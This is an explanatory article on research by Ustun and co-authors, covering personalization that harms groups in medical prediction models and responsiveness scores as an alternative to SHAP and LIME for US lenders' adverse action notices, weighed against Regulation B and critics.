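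Medical models often use sex, age or HIV status because developers expect the extra information to help. It usually improves average accuracy, but it can make predictions worse for people who supply it. Ustun (2024) called this "worsenalization" in a Harvard talk.

*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) uses 101 invented patients to show how personalization can reduce total mistakes while harming one group. All 25 young men and all 25 older women have a condition, while none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. A model without age or sex predicts that nobody has it and makes 50 mistakes. Adding age and sex to a simple linear model reduces the total to 24, but it is now wrong about all 24 young women, and the first model was right about all of them. The new model raises the predicted risk for being young and again for being female, and it can't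 represent the fact that people who are both don't have the condition.

Their test requires training one extra model without the personal information. Every group should do at least as well with the personalized model as with this generic one, and at least as well with its own predictions as it would by claiming to belong to another group. If a group fails either comparison, its members would get better predictions by withholding the information or lying about it.

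Adding age and sex to a model trained on sleep apnoea data from 1,152 patients cut its overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised the error from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These groups are small, so the increases amount to about three extra mistakes among 123 women and one among 49 men. The broader results are more persuasive. Using a standard type of clinical model, Suriyakumar and colleagues found statistically significant harm to at least one group on four of six medical datasets, although at a fairly lenient 10% significance threshold.

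Building a separate model for each group can help, but small groups may not have enough data. In one intensive care dataset, this approach raised the error rate by 10% for HIV-positive patients over 30. A simpler remedy is to use the generic model for any group that personalization harms. The developer still needs to collect the personal information for testing, and Suriyakumar and colleagues say patients should know when it is used only for that purpose. In his talk, Ustun also proposed "participatory systems", which let patients decide at the time of a prediction whether to share the information.

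## What does Ustun think consumer protection law should ask of explanations?

Ustun and co-authors think that when the law makes a company explain a decision, the explanation should help the person affected get a different decision. Cheon, Anneke Wernerfelt and colleagues set out this view in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, published at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. Their main example is the adverse action notice, which US lenders must send to people they turn down.

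### What lenders must disclose

The duty to give reasons dates from 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them.

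The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces Regulation B, gives the details in an official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. Lenders must accurately describe the factors they actually considered and include every principal reason. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. Lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's time there was too short.

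Cheon and colleagues assign three aims to these notices. They can expose discrimination by showing that a protected trait such as sex affected the decision, help applicants spot errors in their records, and support recourse by showing applicants how to gain approval in future. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) lists two goals that legislators, regulators and courts have described: discouraging discrimination, and educating consumers so that they can fix errors or improve their credit. Recourse fits under the second goal, but Congress wanted the notices to do more than support recourse.

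The duty remained in place after a major change to the regulation in 2026. In April the CFPB removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discrimination because of its results, even if the lender did not intend them. The change took effect on 21 July, according to the US Government Accountability Office in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The CFPB's summary of the change, on its page *12 CFR Part 1002*, does not mention notices, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) confirms that the notice requirements remain.

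Shanklin and colleagues also report that in 2025 the CFPB withdrew its guidance on explaining decisions made by complex algorithms. In that guidance, the CFPB had warned lenders that explanations based on "approximate models" might not be accurate enough. The warning applied most directly to LIME, which relies on such a model. The accuracy rule itself remains in force.

The European Union's AI Act gives people a broader but vaguer right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, they can ask for one when an organization relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that significantly affects them. High-risk systems include those used for credit scoring and hiring. The organization must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, a European consumer group, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under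 AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 doesn't mention changing the outcome.

It is unclear whether a rejected borrower can use this right yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gives a start date of 2 August 2026. In July the EU passed amendments, which the institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They keep that date for Article 86, but the rules that classify these systems as high-risk will now not apply until 2 December 2027. The right may therefore depend on a classification that does not apply yet. Under another amendment, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use on that date only if their design later changes significantly. That could exempt many of the scoring models that lenders use now.

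### Reasons without recourse

According to Cheon and colleagues, many lenders choose the principal reasons by scoring every feature with SHAP or LIME and listing the few with the highest scores. A feature can contribute a lot to a prediction even if the applicant can't change it, or if no change they could make to it would win approval. Cheon and colleagues call the result "reasons without recourse".

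In one example, an XGBoost model refused a person credit. SHAP's top four features included age, which the person could not change, and credit utilization (the share of available credit in use), where no permitted change would have helped. Changing either monthly income or the feature for multiple credit lines could have led to approval, but neither was in SHAP's top four.

Their alternative is the responsiveness score, the share of permitted changes to one feature that would give the person the outcome they want:

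*μⱼ(x)* = Pr( *f(x + a)* = 1 | *a* ∈ *Aⱼ(x)* )

Here *x* is the person's features, *f* is the model and 1 means approval. *Aⱼ(x)* is the set of changes the person can make by acting on feature *j*. Each change includes any resulting changes in other features.

Cheon and colleagues illustrate the score with a 24-year-old applicant who has three loans and no guarantor. The applicant can pay off loans or find a guarantor, but can't change their age.

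| Change | Loans | Guarantor | Age | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | No | 24 | Reject |
| Pay off one loan | 2 | No | 24 | Approve |
| Pay off two loans | 1 | No | 24 | Reject |
| Pay off three loans | 0 | No | 24 | Approve |
| Find a guarantor | 3 | Yes | 24 | Approve |

Two of the three possible changes to the number of loans lead to approval, so that feature scores 2/3. The only possible change to the guarantor feature also leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it. A notice based on these scores would list the guarantor first and the loans second, and leave out age.

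The score counts every permitted change equally, as if applicants chose among them at random. Cheon and colleagues defend this by arguing that a notice names a feature without giving an amount, so the feature with the highest score offers the best chance of success. But real applicants don't choose at random. If the permitted range for income runs into the millions, income can score highly because most incomes in that range would win approval, even if the applicant could never earn so much. Cheon and colleagues suggest a version that accounts for how hard each change is, but a lender would first have to find that out for each applicant.

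A person whose features all score zero may have a fixed prediction or may need to change several features at once. The scores are the same in both cases, so the lender would still need recourse verification.

### What the notices left out

Cheon and colleagues trained models on the three lending datasets from the earlier audit and built the notices that lenders might send, each listing up to four features. On the FICO home-equity data, logistic regression rejected 56.1% of people. Of those rejected, 41.0% could have gained approval by changing one feature, 36.8% needed to change several together, and 22.2% had no recourse. SHAP listed no responsive feature in 77.3% of explanations, and LIME listed none in 92.7%.

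Only 41.0% of the rejected applicants had any responsive feature, so a method that explains every denial must fail for at least 59.0% of them. A fairer comparison includes only the applicants who had a responsive feature. SHAP listed at least one such feature for about 55% of these applicants, and LIME did so for about 18%.

Cheon and colleagues also tried a simple repair, removing features that nobody can change and then picking SHAP's top four from the rest. The table gives results for logistic regression, as shares of everyone the model rejected. The last three columns show how often a method listed at least one responsive feature.

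| Dataset | Could succeed by changing one feature | LIME | SHAP | SHAP without unchangeable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

On the Give Me Some Credit data, the repaired version of SHAP reached about 92% of the people it could have helped, so a lender with similar data could fix much of the problem without computing responsiveness scores. On the German data, the repaired version still missed more than half of the people it could have helped.

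The repaired notices also contained many useless items. On the FICO data, only 0.2% of them listed nothing but responsive features, partly because they always named four features, while the responsiveness-based notices averaged only 2.3 for people who had any responsive features. The responsiveness-based notices necessarily listed only responsive features, because the method leaves out any feature that scores zero. The experiment did not test whether applicants who receive such notices go on to get loans.

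### Earning less to get a loan

Even a responsive feature can mislead an applicant if the notice gives no direction or amount. Cheon and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on a version of the Give Me Some Credit data with exact amounts instead of bands. One rejected applicant earned 4,100 a month and could have gained approval by changing their income only if they earned at least 581 less. Another was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66%, rejected them at 55%, and approved them again at any level below about 50%.

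Responsiveness scores alone would not protect the first applicant. Income is a responsive feature for them, so the notice could list it, and almost anyone who read "income" would try to earn more. Regulation B allows lenders to list a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, considered a model that rewards lower earnings and thought it unrealistic that a real lender would use one. Cheon and colleagues found this pattern in a model they trained themselves, so they have not shown that lenders' models contain it. A lender can also prevent it during training by requiring that a higher income never count against an applicant.

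Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME explanations for this model named even one feature that would reliably help if the applicant changed it enough in the direction most people would expect. Cheon and colleagues therefore think notices may need to include the direction in which a feature should change and the threshold it should reach. This would help applicants, but Barocas and colleagues point out that giving more detail brings lenders closer to revealing the whole model, which they have commercial reasons to keep secret.

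### What Ustun and co-authors want the law to require

Cheon and colleagues want lawmakers and regulators to give clearer rules on what explanations must contain and how companies should produce them. If an explanation is supposed to support recourse, the company should have to use a method designed for that purpose. They argue that responsiveness scores "can readily be used in place of methods like SHAP and LIME".

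For fixed predictions, Ustun and his coauthors suggest that lenders withhold the explanation and alert the model's developers or a regulator. Any list of features might give applicants with fixed predictions false hope. One person with a refusal letter can't tell that the model rejects everyone like them, but a regulator who received many such alerts could. Regulation B's notice rules don't require lenders to report fixed predictions, so this would take a new rule.

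The proposal does less for people who need to change several features together. They were 36.8% of those rejected in the FICO example. Cheon and colleagues would warn them that features may not work independently. These applicants can still get approved, and a tool that recommends combinations of changes could show them how.

### Would current law allow it?

Replacing SHAP's list with a list of responsive features could violate Regulation B. A lender must disclose a person's age if it was a principal reason for a refusal, even though age has a responsiveness score of zero. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender that automatically rejects applicants for a single fact, such as being a minor, must disclose that fact. A minor cannot change this, so a notice that listed only responsive features would omit the one reason the law requires.

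Withholding explanations would also conflict with the law, because people with fixed predictions have the same right to reasons as any other rejected applicant. On the FICO data, only the 41.0% with a responsive feature would get a list under the proposal. A lender would violate Regulation B if it gave the other 59.0% no reasons and did not tell them they could ask for some.

The CFPB does leave lenders some freedom in choosing the principal reasons. Lenders may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. For a simple points system, SHAP does nearly the same thing. If the features are independent, a feature's SHAP score is the applicant's points for it minus the average. The CFPB also accepts other methods if they produce "substantially similar" results. This is awkward for Cheon and colleagues, whose case for responsiveness scores depends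 on those scores highlighting different features from SHAP.

Shanklin and colleagues support their side with an example. It uses a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing principal reasons. The method compares a rejected applicant with an approved one and, much as SHAP does, divides the difference in their risk scores among the factors. In the example, a short credit history and high credit utilization add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 each to short history and high utilization, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries.

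The applicant's score is therefore 9.5 above the approved applicant's. Suppose the lender accepts anyone up to 6 above. Removing the late payments would lower the difference only to 6.5, and removing the inquiries only to 7, so neither would be enough. Reducing credit utilization would remove the entire joint effect and lower the difference to 5.5, enough for approval, but the notice doesn't mention it. If the lender had recorded the utilization wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

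Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules do not settle how lenders should rank factors that work together, and that the notice's educational purpose favours pointing applicants to changes that matter. They also describe a case that is a problem for responsiveness scores. Suppose an applicant has two bad marks, either of which is enough to trigger a penalty, so fixing one leaves the penalty in place. If the applicant would be approved without the penalty, both marks score zero and the notice mentions neither, although together they caused the refusal.

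### When the reason should be something nobody can change

Barocas and colleagues object to the idea behind "reasons without recourse". They distinguish explanations that justify a decision from those that guide the person towards a better one. They argue that the features that are hardest to change may be exactly the ones a justification should disclose. A list of easy changes could hide the fact that a decision depended largely on race, and could lead the applicant to believe they controlled the outcome. This is a serious problem because the notice requirement comes from a law against discrimination.

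Notices that mention features people can't change, such as age, can also help applicants correct errors. A lender may have the wrong date of birth on file, and the applicant is more likely to find the mistake if the notice mentions age.

Barocas and colleagues also worry about the power lenders gain by choosing what to highlight. A lender that uses responsiveness scores has to decide which changes count as possible, and could do so in its own interest. Cheon and colleagues limit this risk, as the earlier audit did, by using only constraints that nobody could dispute. They suggest asking applicants about any other limits they face. Barocas and colleagues see a drawback to that too, because a lender would need to know about someone's health, family and plans to judge what they can realistically change.

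Ustun, Cheon and their co-authors partly answer this by arguing that the other aims of explanation have separate solutions, and that audits and less discriminatory models can deal with discrimination. This division is reasonable, but the answer was stronger before the CFPB removed the effects test, because lenders now have less legal reason to look for less discriminatory models. That makes it more important for the notice to reveal any protected trait that affected the decision. The researchers offer no separate remedy for errors in a person's records, and they do not discuss the rule against leaving out principal reasons.

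A lender could avoid most of the conflict by sending a notice that gives the principal reasons, including those the applicant can't change, and separately lists any changes that would have led to approval. The CFPB's commentary sets no maximum number of reasons and does not forbid further advice. Someone with a fixed prediction would then learn why the lender refused them and that no change they could have made would have led to approval.
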